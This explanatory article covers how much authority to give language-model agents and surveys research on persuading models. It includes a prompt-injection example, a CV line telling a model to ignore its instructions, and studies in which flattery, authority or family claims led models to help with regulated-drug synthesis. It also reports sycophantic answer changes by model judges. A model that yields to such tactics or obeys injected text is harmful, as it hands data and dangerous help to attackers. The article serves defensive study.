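# How Far to Trust Language Models with Decisions, Private Data and Sensitive Tasks

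## What it means to give a language model authority

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Most people know these models as chatbots, where someone types a question, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. Companies now also connect models to mailboxes, web browsers, payment systems and databases. A model with such tools is an agent, meaning that its output can read data or change things outside the conversation. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) contrasts a chatbot that helps draft an email reply with an agent that can receive a colleague's message, write an answer and send it.

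A language model has authority when its output can take effect (a decision stands, data is sent, money is paid) without someone else deciding again. A model that can send messages therefore has more authority than one that can only draft them. Reliance is how far a person or system acts on the output without checking it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a mole and then cancels a doctor's appointment relies on it heavily, though the chatbot has no authority. A shop's refund assistant that can pay out $50 has authority even if the manager distrusts it and checks the payments every morning.

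Reliance can turn into authority without anyone intending it. If a clerk has to approve each refund and approves them all unread, the model is effectively making the decisions, even if the procedure says otherwise. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) attributes part of the confusion to appearances, since a chat window looks like conversation and delegated work looks like control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as a transfer of responsibility and accountability along with authority, a definition that doesn't suit software well. Employees act more carefully because they know they may face consequences later for a reckless act. When an AI system acts recklessly, the *Accountability Asymmetry* paper points out, the response happens around the system, so some person or company has to be accountable.

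### Decisions, data and the power to act

An operator can let a model make decisions, access data, or take actions such as sending, deleting, buying or changing a setting. The decisions might include whether a claim qualifies or, as in Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, whether a patient gets more of a drug. An operator can grant each of these powers without the others, and much security advice is about keeping them separate. RK (2026), in *AI agents are exposing a security gap*, argues that an agent that only needs to read a customer record should not hold a credential that can also write to it. Developers often grant the broader credential anyway because it is the fastest way to get a demonstration working.

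Even read-only access carries risk, because a model that has read a private letter may repeat its contents to the next person who asks. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that range from allowing reads, to allowing low-risk actions, to allowing everything. Its list of actions that may need extra review includes sharing health or financial information, as well as making purchases and deleting files.

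Consumers already grant all of this on a large scale. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched on September 8, 2026, can send email, book travel and fill out forms. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts that a quarter of them use it daily. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that shopping is the most common use and that the average purchase is over $200. In the first week, Meta had to ask its payment processor, Stripe, to raise credit limits.

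OpenAI's equivalent, Dots, opened to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2, 2026. Dots browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, Forlini (2026) wrote for Fortune in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. They ask before changing a password, permanently deleting data or installing software, according to Forlini's September report, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (2026), and users can add their own rules. Otherwise, a Dot works on its own and contacts its user when something needs attention. Although the appeal of such agents is that they handle things for the user, OpenAI's help page for another of its agents, *ChatGPT agent*, advises against open-ended prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything."

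### From advice to no review

How much authority an output has depends largely on whether and when a human reviews it. A model that handles refund requests for a shop, for example, has the least authority when it only advises a clerk, who reads its opinion along with the file and makes the decision. Under prior review, the model prepares each refund and a clerk checks it before the money moves. Under later review, the money moves at once and the clerk checks every refund afterwards, which works well only if the shop can get its money back. Under sampled review, the clerk checks only a random share of refunds, which gives the shop a good estimate of how often the model errs but leaves most individual errors uncorrected. The model has the most authority when nobody checks its refunds at all.

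Most real arrangements mix these steps through escalation, in which a case that falls outside set limits passes from the model to a human. The shop might let the model settle refunds under $100 and send the rest to a clerk. RK would base such limits on how much damage the action could do, not on how confident the model sounds. OpenAI's workplace agents use a version of this in which actions that write or change something need human approval by default, according to its *Workspace agents security overview*, though whoever builds the agent can change the default.

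Engineers have ranked automation in this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver is involved only when the agent fails, reaches a risky state or needs permission. The framework leaves open how to prevent "meaningless approvals" at that level. This question matters for the whole scale, because prior review provides no check when the reviewer has stopped reading what they approve.

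### Why a model can be talked into things

Ordinary software keeps instructions separate from the data they work on. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains this with databases. For years attackers could type a database command into a field on a web page and have the database run it. Programmers solved the problem with queries that fix the command in advance, so the database cannot treat the field's contents as an instruction. A language model has no such separation. It receives the operator's rules, the user's question and the text of an incoming email as one stream, and predicts the next piece of text from all of it. Developers can label some of the stream as data and train the model to give the operator's instructions priority. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder,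 but argues that the underlying technology still does not distinguish instructions from data, and doubts that the problem will ever be fully solved.

A second reason is training. After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further on ratings of its answers, and answers that do what the person asked generally get higher ratings. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, but a good reason for helping makes a model more likely to help. A false reason in the same words has much the same effect, because the model usually cannot check who is typing or whether the story is true.

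The output also depends on chance. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore be refused once and granted five minutes later. A rule in the operator's instructions, such as a 30-day limit on refunds, makes a late refund less likely but doesn't rule it out.

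Persuading a model means changing its answer by argument, appeal or pressure. Suppose a customer asks a model for a refund a week after the deadline, and it refuses. The customer then mentions ten years of loyalty and a brother who is a lawyer, and the model grants the refund, though nothing about the deadline has changed. A model's persuadability is how much its answer depends on who argues, or how, when the merits stay the same. A change in the merits should still change the answer, and a model that ignored a receipt proving a later purchase date would be useless.

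Prompt injection is text, either typed to a model or placed in material it reads, that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The CV is untrusted text, meaning text from an author with no right to instruct the model, such as an incoming email, a web page or a product review. The line between prompt injection and persuasion is blurry. Roughly, the customer with the lawyer brother is trying to influence a judgment that the shop asked the model to make, while the candidate is trying to replace the recruiter's task with another.

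### The confused deputy

Either technique becomes more serious when the model holds privileges that the other party lacks. The model can then become a confused deputy, a program that someone gets to use its legitimate privileges on behalf of a person who lacks them. It is like a caretaker who is entitled to carry a master key but believes a stranger's story and opens a flat the stranger has no right to enter. The account takeovers through Meta's assistant for recovering Instagram accounts are a recent case.

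The term "confused deputy" is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

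Hardy's explanation was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and couldn't keep them apart. Its code had been correct when its programmers wrote it, and nobody had fooled it in the ordinary sense. Hardy's remedy was to make the customer supply the permission along with the file, so that a customer with no right to the billing file could not direct the compiler to it. David C thinks the problem is worse for language models, because a programmer can repair a compiler, whereas a model is "inherently confusable". The post therefore recommends limiting a model's privileges to those of the party whose text it is processing. A model reading mail from strangers, for example, should have no tools that a stranger couldn't have.

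A related safeguard is the authorization check, in which ordinary code outside the model tests whether the person asking is entitled to the action. RK claims that weaknesses of this kind persist unchanged under a better model. That seems too strong, since a model that follows fewer injected instructions does reduce the number of successful injections. But the claim holds for the Tymshare case, where a more capable compiler with the same permissions and no information about the customer's rights would still have lost the bills.

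### When review pays

Human review is the other obvious safeguard, but it is weakened by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgment or the evidence should have corrected it. For example, a driver might follow the navigation system past a "road closed" sign. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured this bias in 80 students doing a simulated flight task. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but that their gauges were always right. The aid gave six directives that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them. The aid also failed to announce six real events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

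The students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith does not explain the result. They still responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events with the aid, compared with 84 without it. An aid can improve overall performance while making people worse at catching its mistakes. These were students busy with a demanding tracking task, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a clerk or a doctor.

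Whether to pay for a check on each output comes down to four quantities. Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, L the loss if a wrong one takes effect, d the share of errors that the reviewer catches and c the cost of one review. On average a review prevents a loss of d·p·L, so it pays when

d·p·L > c.

Suppose a wrong output costs $10,000, a review costs $20 and reviewers catch half of the errors. If the model errs 1% of the time, each review saves an average of 0.5 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $50, but at an error rate of 0.1% it saves only $5, less than it costs. The break-even error rate is the cost of a review divided by the product of the share of errors caught and the cost of an error, which here is 0.4%. If reviewers caught only about 35% of errors, the share of wrong directives that Skitka's students resisted, the break-even rate would rise to just under 0.6%.

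The same calculation works for small stakes. On a $200 purchase with a 1% chance of a total loss, a check that catches half the errors is worth a dollar, or three minutes of a shopper's time at $20 an hour. For review after the action, the loss L should include only the part that someone can still undo. The rule also leaves out who bears the cost and the loss. If a company bears the cost of review, c, while its customers bear most of L, review will be worthwhile for the company less often than it is for everyone together.

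### When someone is attacking

The rule assumes that errors occur by accident at a steady rate, but an attacker looks for them and can try repeatedly. A model may make one error in a thousand on ordinary refund requests, which on the figures above would justify dropping the review, and still fail far more often on requests designed to break it.

Say that each attempt succeeds with probability q. Then it fails with probability 1−q, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1−q)^n. The chance of at least one success is

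1−(1−q)^n.

If each attempt has a q = 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes n = 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt. Making the model ten times more resistant, so that q = 0.1%, lowers the chance over 100 attempts, but it climbs back to about 63% after 1,000 attempts, which a script can easily make. If reviewers stop half of the successful attempts, q falls from 1% to 0.5%, but the chance over 100 attempts falls only from 63% to 39%. Even that assumes reviewers are no more likely to miss an attack than an ordinary mistake.

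The formula holds only if attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. Real attempts may not be, and the formula can then overestimate or underestimate the attacker's chance of success. If q is 1% because one system in a hundred has a flaw and the others have none, the chance that any of 100 attempts against a single system succeeds is still only 1%. An attacker who learns from each refusal, or who finds a text that works and reuses it elsewhere, does better than the formula predicts.

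Operators can reduce n, the number of attempts, as well as q, the chance that each attempt succeeds. If q is 1%, a limit of five attempts per account keeps the attacker's overall chance of success to about 5%, as long as the attacker can't open new accounts. Logging failed tool calls, which David C recommends, can also help because attackers usually have to refine an attack, and the failures may give them away before they succeed. An attacker can't change the result of an authorization check by rewording a request. If the check's code is sound, q is zero for the actions it covers, and the overall chance of success stays zero after any number of attempts.

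## Experiments on persuading models to break their own rules

An attacker's chance of success on a single attempt depends partly on how the attacker asks. Psychologists have studied this in people for decades. Robert Cialdini, one of the best known, sorts persuasion tactics into seven principles: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, published in the journal PNAS in May 2026, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, including Cialdini, tested whether each principle makes language models more likely to help with something their developers trained them to refuse.

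The team tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which are smaller, faster models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three ran with reasoning switched on, so they wrote out intermediate steps before answering. Every conversation included a request for help making a regulated substance. The researchers chose six substances from US government control lists, one from each of six categories, after running a pilot to find ones that the models sometimes helped with and sometimes refused. This makes an effect easier to see, but it also means that the average compliance rate can't be used to estimate how often these models help with such requests in general.

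For each principle, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts. The treatment prompt used the principle, and the control prompt left it out but had a similar length, tone and context. In the authority pair, for example, a famous scientist asks the question in one version and a stranger asks it in the other. Comparing the treatment prompt with a bare request would have mixed up the effect of the famous name with the effect of a longer, chattier message.

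The full design was 3 models × 6 substances × 7 principles × 2 prompt types × 500 runs, or 126,000 conversations. With 500 runs per combination, a rate near 50% has a standard error of only about two percentage points.

Another model scored each answer as no compliance (a refusal), partial compliance (ingredients named, but key details such as quantities held back) or full compliance (a detailed procedure). Two human raters checked a sample of 70 conversations, according to *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026). Their scores correlated with the model's at about 0.73, which is good but leaves room for mistakes. If the scoring model errs equally often on treatment and control answers, its mistakes shrink the measured effect and can't create one. The scale graded how specific an answer was and didn't assess whether the chemistry would work.

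### Seven principles

Compliance, counting partial answers, rose from 35.3% in the control conversations to 51.3% in the treatment conversations. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Each row of the table pools 18,000 conversations.

| Principle | The cue in the treatment prompt | Control | Treatment | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
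| Authority | A recognised expert is asking | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | The model has already answered a milder, related request | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Liking | The user praises the model | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | The user has gone to some trouble for the model | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | Other people do the same | 57% | 76% | 19 |
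| Unity | The person asking is family | 23% | 45% | 22 |

Meincke and colleagues warn against using the last column to rank the principles, because the effects depend heavily on how they worded each one. The control column supports this warning. All seven control prompts asked the same models for the same six substances without using the principle being tested, yet compliance ranged from 19% to 57%. This 38-point difference between prompts meant to be neutral is larger than the gain from any of the principles.

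The control and treatment conversations also differ more in the commitment experiment than in the others. The control is a single request, while the treatment adds an earlier exchange in which the model gives a related answer. Since a model predicts its next words from everything in the conversation, an earlier compliant answer may affect the next one whether or not anything like human consistency is involved. In the unity experiment, the control and treatment prompts differ only in who is asking.

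### The 2025 study and the role of reasoning

An earlier paper by much of the same team, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), found a far larger effect. In 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model that does not reason before answering, compliance rose from about 33% to 72%. Dolan reports that the researchers later ran another 98,000 conversations with other insults and compounds, and that the effect held up.

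The drop from a gain of about 39 points to one of 16 may partly reflect progress, but the experiments also differed. Half of the earlier one used a request to insult the user, and a model is much easier to talk into that than into helping with drug synthesis. The later study also used different substances and newly written prompts. The scarcity results show how much such differences can matter. In 2025, a deadline raised compliance with the insult request from 13% to 85%, making scarcity one of the strongest principles, but in 2026 it was among the weakest.

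The authors conclude that reasoning models resist persuasion better than older models, but still not reliably. The evidence that they are unreliable is good, since all three models tested had reasoning on and all three could still be persuaded. It is harder to establish that reasoning improves resistance, because the study did not run the same model with reasoning on and off, and newer safety training could explain the improvement just as well.

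There is some direct evidence that reasoning plays a part. The models' written-out steps sometimes identified the tactic, for example by noting that the user was trying to flatter them. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance plummets when a newer model detects a tactic, so they had to make the cues subtler, for instance by hiding a deadline in a long list of dull technical details. The 16 points therefore measure what prompts can do after experienced researchers have adjusted them to escape notice. A user who tries crude flattery may do worse than one who simply asks. The paper's claim that persuasion needs no special expertise is slightly overstated, although hiding a deadline in a list takes more patience than technical skill.

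### Larger and newer models

In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) found that five turns of argument overcame some refusals by Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3.5, with large differences by model and topic. The effect is therefore not limited to small models, which might be unusually easy to persuade.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports an August 2026 test of the door-in-the-face technique on nine models, including the three from the Wharton study and several larger ones. The technique is to ask for too much, be turned down, and then ask for what one wanted all along. In Cialdini's original 1975 field experiment, it raised agreement from 16.7% to 50%. Jordan's larger request was to rank every institution of a certain kind, call the ranking objectively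 correct and insult anyone who disagreed. The smaller request was for an opinion that singled out one such institution for criticism.

Claude Opus 5 answered the smaller request 29.3% of the time when Jordan asked it directly and 65.8% of the time after it had refused the larger one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%, and GPT-5.6 sol's fell from 58.8% to 43.3%. Among the Wharton models, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell by 16 percentage points, and the other two showed no significant change.

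These results count against the Wharton team's broader conclusion that susceptibility to persuasion is "a property of LLMs as a class." Haiku 4.5 became more compliant under all seven of Cialdini's principles but less compliant under a technique that Cialdini made famous. Social context seems to change all the models' answers, but the direction of the change varies, at least for this technique. Recognizing the tactic doesn't obviously explain the drops in compliance, since none of the 5,400 replies that followed a larger request mentioned a persuasion tactic.

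Jordan suggests that a model tends to stay consistent with its own previous refusal. Giving a mild opinion can be consistent with that refusal, but providing a smaller amount of the same forbidden material is not. Results from public safety benchmarks fit this idea. Most of the requests that models refused there were for something usable, such as instructions or code, and the technique produced no significant gain on these for any model. Opus 5 became 13.3 points less likely to comply. The headline gains therefore apply to opinions, and Jordan's 60 questions are all variations on a single type.

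### Where the susceptibility comes from

Meincke and colleagues offer a two-part explanation, which they call plausible but unproven. First, models learn from vast amounts of human writing, in which people defer to experts, return favours and treat relatives more leniently than strangers. Second, later training on human ratings rewards answers that seem polite and cooperative. On this account, a model that learns to predict how people respond to a sister or a professor will respond the same way when a prompt mentions one. An observation that Meincke and Shapiro shared with Dolan fits the first part. Telling a model that a survey of people favoured an action made it more likely to take that action, while citing a survey of AIs had no effect.

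In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) tested how rank affects persuasion by having models play 14 pairs of superiors and subordinates, such as a school principal and a teacher. One side tried to change the other's mind or asked for something a model should refuse. All six models were easier to persuade in the subordinate role. GPT-5 was persuaded 18.2% of the time as a subordinate and 15.7% as a superior, and it complied with 7.4% of unsafe requests as a subordinate and 5.2% as a superior. The largest gap in persuasion for any model was 6.4 percentage points. These differences are small, and some of the "unsafe" requests were as mild as asking for a dirty joke.

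The researchers then compared versions of two other models before and after preference tuning, the stage that trains a model on comparisons between answers. The gap barely grew, from 3.4 to 3.8 points in one model and from 2.7 to 2.9 in the other, which suggests that this stage did little to teach the models to defer. Vijjini and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the original training text, and Vijjini told Science News (*AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*) that models are "simply copying" the dynamics of real conversations. The comparison doesn't quite establish that, because the earlier versions had already been trained on example answers, which could have taught deference too.

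Human text alone also can't easily explain Jordan's results, because models that presumably learned from much the same writing moved in opposite directions. Most likely, models learn the social patterns from human text, and each company's later training determines how strongly those patterns show up and occasionally their direction. Model size also matters, but its effect varies. The status gap in persuasion was 6.1 points in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.6 points in a related 70-billion-parameter model, but in other experiments some larger models were easier to sway than smaller ones.

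Operators often tell a model what job it holds, so the findings on rank matter in practice. A business that describes its model as a junior assistant may make it slightly more deferential to anyone who claims to be a manager. Vijjini and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the model not to defer. GPT-5's rate of being persuaded fell below 2%, but it fell for superiors and subordinates alike. The instruction made the model almost impossible to persuade, which is a problem when the other party is right.

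### Beliefs under repeated pressure

In the experiments so far, persuasion mostly got models to do things they should have refused. It can also make them give up correct answers, which matters for any model that advises on facts. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked six models 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and whether statements were hateful, then argued for the wrong answer over several turns. After each of the first four turns, they asked the original question again separately, to detect models that had changed their answer while still politely disagreeing in the conversation.

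Robustness here is 100% minus the share of questions on which a model started with the right answer and switched to the wrong one by the fourth turn. Averaged over the six models, it was 43.5% for general facts and 18.0% for medical questions. GPT-4o mini, the most robust overall, scored 84.0% on facts and 42.9% on medicine. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, usually switched to the wrong answer on the first turn. In the Qwen family, however, a 7-billion-parameter model was more robust (49.3%) than one ten times its size (32.5%).

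All six models are well behind the best ones now available, so the 18% is not a forecast for a current medical assistant. The drop on medical questions is more worrying than the exact figure, because all six did worse on them than on general facts. There is some evidence from clinical cases that newer systems have the problem too. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (2026) covers 67 patients with unruptured brain aneurysms, where it is often unclear whether to treat. Changing who was speaking and how anxious they sounded affected ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in different ways. An anxious patient who wanted treatment made Claude hedge in 19.4% of cases without changing which treatment it favoured. None of the framings consistently brought a model closer to the specialists' judgment.

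Users can shift a model's answers without arguing. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) collected 14,400 answers from six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that the way a user framed a question shifted the answers even on factual topics.

Huang and colleagues also tried to make the models harder to persuade. They trained each one on 400 conversations in which models had given way, together with responses that identified the tactic and kept the correct answer. GPT-4o mini's robustness rose from 60.1% to 98.6%, and that of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 35.7% to 79.3%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model's robustness rose only from 13.1% to 13.7%, but a simple instruction to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments raised it to 39.2%. The training method may partly explain the uneven results, because the researchers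 used OpenAI's own service for GPT-4o mini and a cheaper technique for the rest.

Asking the models to state their confidence with each answer lowered average robustness in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject. These scores measure how well a model resists false arguments, so a model could reach 98.6% by ignoring every argument, including a doctor's valid correction. Anyone choosing a model to buy based on such a score would also want to know how often it changes a wrong answer when given a good reason.

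### Refusals as a safeguard in sensitive work

For a company that gives a model access to private records, the most useful lesson from the Wharton research is that a model that usually refuses a request may still comply if someone keeps repeating it. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 6% of the time when a stranger approached the character it was playing and 66% of the time when that character's sister did. Changing a few words in the invented scene made a large difference. But someone who just repeated the stranger's request in new conversations would also have a better than 66% chance of at least one success by the 18th attempt, so persuasion mainly saves the attacker time.

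A company should therefore not rely on a model's refusal alone to protect another person's data. The cues that worked in these experiments, such as claiming to be a relative, to have official standing or to face a deadline, are ones a dishonest caller would naturally use. If the relationship matters, the company has to confirm it outside the conversation, with an authorization check or a person who can look at documents.

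Someone who tests an assistant only with neutral requests measures something like the control rate, but actual callers will sound urgent or important. The tests also need repeating when the model changes. Eight of the nine models Jordan tested were available only under names that the provider can switch to a new version, so a result from August may not apply to the same service in December.

The percentages don't carry over to agents. The models in the Wharton study answered questions and held no privileges, and the researchers had picked requests that models already refused inconsistently. An agent that controls access to customer files could be harder to persuade, because its operator can give it explicit rules and put checks in the code around it. It could also be easier to persuade, because developers work hard at training models to refuse drug synthesis but can't train a general-purpose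 model to know whether a particular caller may see a particular file. In other jobs, such as weighing a legal argument or a customer's plea for a discount, the model is supposed to be open to persuasion.

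## Language models as judges of legal disputes

A judge has to be open to persuasion. The legal principle *audi alteram partem* ("hear the other side") requires that each party be heard before the decision, which would be pointless if no argument could change the outcome. But a judge should also decide the case on its merits, not simply side with the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, tested how language models handle these two demands.

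The researchers needed disputes without an obvious answer, since a competent judge should get an easy case right regardless of who argues it. They chose 15 appeals on which the human judges had split, five each from the US Courts of Appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. OpenAI's o1 model summarized each case in three paragraphs on the facts and two on the real parties' arguments.

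Four models served as advocates: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They were chosen because pilot work had suggested that some of them argued much better than others. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. For half of the arguments, the model was given only the facts and the legal question, and for the other half it was also given the real parties' arguments. Each model wrote five versions of each argument, for a total of 1,200 (15 cases × 2 sides × 2 kinds of briefing × 5 versions × 4 advocates).

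The judges were 20 model configurations, many of them the same model using different amounts of reasoning. For each trial, the researchers drew a case at random, picked arguments for the two sides from different advocates, and shuffled the order of the sides. Every judge received the same prompts and had to name the winner on the last line. The researchers discarded 35 of about 24,000 trials in which the judge named no clear winner. They kept the occasional answer whose last line seemed to contradict the reasoning above it.

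### Measuring the advocate's effect

Because chance decides which side an advocate argues, the merits of the cases should cancel out. An advocate that wins well over half of its trials must owe this to its arguments. For a given judge and a given pair of advocates, Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as

p2 = |m1 − m2| / 2n,

where m1 and m2 are the numbers of trials each advocate won against the other and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other 25, p2 is 50/200, or 0.25. This is the distance between the stronger advocate's 75% and an even 50%. The score is 0 when the two advocates do equally well and 0.5 when one of them always wins.

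The researchers average over all six pairs of advocates by adding up the differences in wins and dividing by twice the total number of trials. If a second pair split another 100 trials 55 to 45, the average over the two pairs would be (50 + 10)/400, or 0.15. With roughly 100 trials per pair, as here, a judge that tossed a coin would average about 0.04 rather than 0, because the formula counts every chance imbalance as persuasion.

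Doubling the score gives the difference between a party's win rate with the better advocate and its win rate with the worse one. At p2 = 0.25, the difference is 50 percentage points, so swapping the advocates would change the winner in at least half of the trials.

The averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocates won about 58% to 70% of the time. For each judge's most lopsided pair, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.41, and the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The table gives the lowest and highest figures in each group of judges. "Open" models have weights that anyone can download. The last two columns come from follow-up experiments, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro.

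| Judges | Average score | Widest gap | Winner changes when the order is reversed | Answer changes after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large closed (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1) | 0.10–0.13 | 0.16–0.29 | 11–18% | 7–19% |
| Large open (DeepSeek 3.1, Qwen3-32B) | 0.14–0.20 | 0.25–0.41 | 16–26% | 74–93% |
| Small closed (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano) | 0.08–0.20 | 0.13–0.35 | 22–58% | 29–82% |
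| Small open (Mistral Small, Magistral Small, Qwen3-8B) | 0.10–0.13 | 0.18–0.28 | 28–38% | 72–86% |

The large closed models did best overall, but the advocate still affected their results considerably. Based on their widest gaps, swapping the strongest and weakest advocates would have changed at least 30% to 60% of the results, depending on the model. More reasoning slightly lowered the average score in five of six comparisons within this group.

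### When a low score is a bad sign

On the first two columns alone, the small open models look about as steady as the large closed ones. But a judge can get a low score either by forming its own view of a case and keeping to it, or by failing to see which argument is better and choosing more or less at random. The researchers ran the follow-up experiments because the formula doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

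In one experiment, each judge decided a case on the facts alone and then, in a fresh prompt, received the same facts with a GPT-5.1 argument for the opposite side. A judge with its own view of the case should often keep its original answer. The large closed models mostly did, while the small open models changed theirs around three quarters of the time or more. The small models therefore probably scored low in the main experiment because they couldn't choose between two arguments that each seemed convincing.

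GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning is the clearest example. It had the lowest average persuadability score of any judge, at 0.08 to 0.09, so anyone who picked a judge by that score alone would have picked it. Yet it changed its answer after 82% of the one-sided arguments. When the researchers reversed the order of the parties, it named a different winner in 58% of trials, about as often as if it had chosen at random. In the main experiment, it showed a significant preference for one party in only six to eight of the 15 cases, depending on how the advocates had been briefed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a slightly higher average but showed such a preference in 11 to 13 cases.

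The order of the parties has no legal significance, so even the lowest figure, 11%, looks bad. Some models consistently favored one position. Mistral Small, for example, chose the party presented second in 65% of trials. Part of the effect is noise, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. But Suttle and Lillis argue that noise is too small to explain most of the changes, since the models usually gave their most common answer when they saw no arguments.

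That comparison understates the noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro, in its higher reasoning setting, gave its most common answer 92% of the time, so two identical runs could disagree in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or 15%, of cases. Noise alone could therefore explain its 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, in its higher setting, gave its most common answer 97% of the time. The same calculation gives at most 6% for that model, but the actual figure was 18%, so order probably mattered there, unless the arguments themselves made the model noisier. Either way, an operator could run each case in both orders and refer it to a human when the winner changes.

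In a second version of the one-sided experiment, the model was shown its own first decision before the opposing argument. GPT-5.1 then changed its answer less often, in 6% to 11% of trials instead of 17% to 19%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer more often, in 55% to 66% of trials instead of 11% to 18%. Suttle and Lillis attribute the increase to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Having two opposing advocates largely removes the problem, since there is no single user to agree with, but an official who asks a chatbot for a legal opinion and then disputes the answer lacks that protection.

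### Substance or style

Persuasion improves a decision when a better argument wins by raising a point of law the judge would have missed. It is harder to defend a judge that prefers the better-written of two briefs making the same points.

To separate the two, the researchers had an advocate argue against a copy of itself. One copy was given the real parties' arguments, and the other was given only the facts. The copy with the arguments won more often in all eight combinations of two advocates and four judges, so legal content does seem to count. But its win rate ranged from 51% to 68%, and only the highest figure was statistically significant on its own. Giving the real arguments to all four advocates also did little to narrow the gaps between them. Those gaps should have narrowed if weaker advocates lost mainly because they missed the best points.

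Scores were also lower for Irish cases than for American ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. Suttle and Lillis take this as a sign that judges respond to legal substance, because models have presumably seen far more US law in training and can evaluate arguments about it better. But the advocates have seen more US law too, which could widen the gap between good and bad advocates. There were also only five cases from each country.

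As a check on the model judges, two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair on the same side of the same case, and picked the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of the pairs, not far above chance. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. The model judges also consistently rated GPT-4o lowest, but neither graduate did, so the models were apparently reacting to something that mattered less to the graduates.

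One possible explanation is the type of argument. GPT-4o relied mainly on the purpose of a law in 66% of its submissions and on the wording in 14%, while GPT-5.1 used the two about equally. Submissions built on the wording won more often, but this could just mean that weak cases lose, since lawyers often turn to purpose when the wording is against them. The strength of the cases can't explain the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, because both argued the same sides of the same cases. The classification of arguments is rough, because it was done by another model that matched the researchers' own labels for the main argument only half the time.

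### What human judges would score

Nobody knows how persuadable human judges are on this measure. To find out, researchers would have to put the same cases, argued by different lawyers, before many judges, which Suttle and Lillis leave to future work. Clients pay for good lawyers because they expect them to make a difference, so the human score is unlikely to be 0, but it could be above or below that of the best models. Without a human score, readers can use the models' scores to help compare them with each other, but can't tell whether a model is more persuadable than the judge it would replace. For Suttle and Lillis, how much a good advocate should matter is ultimately a political question about how the justice system treats people who argue badly.

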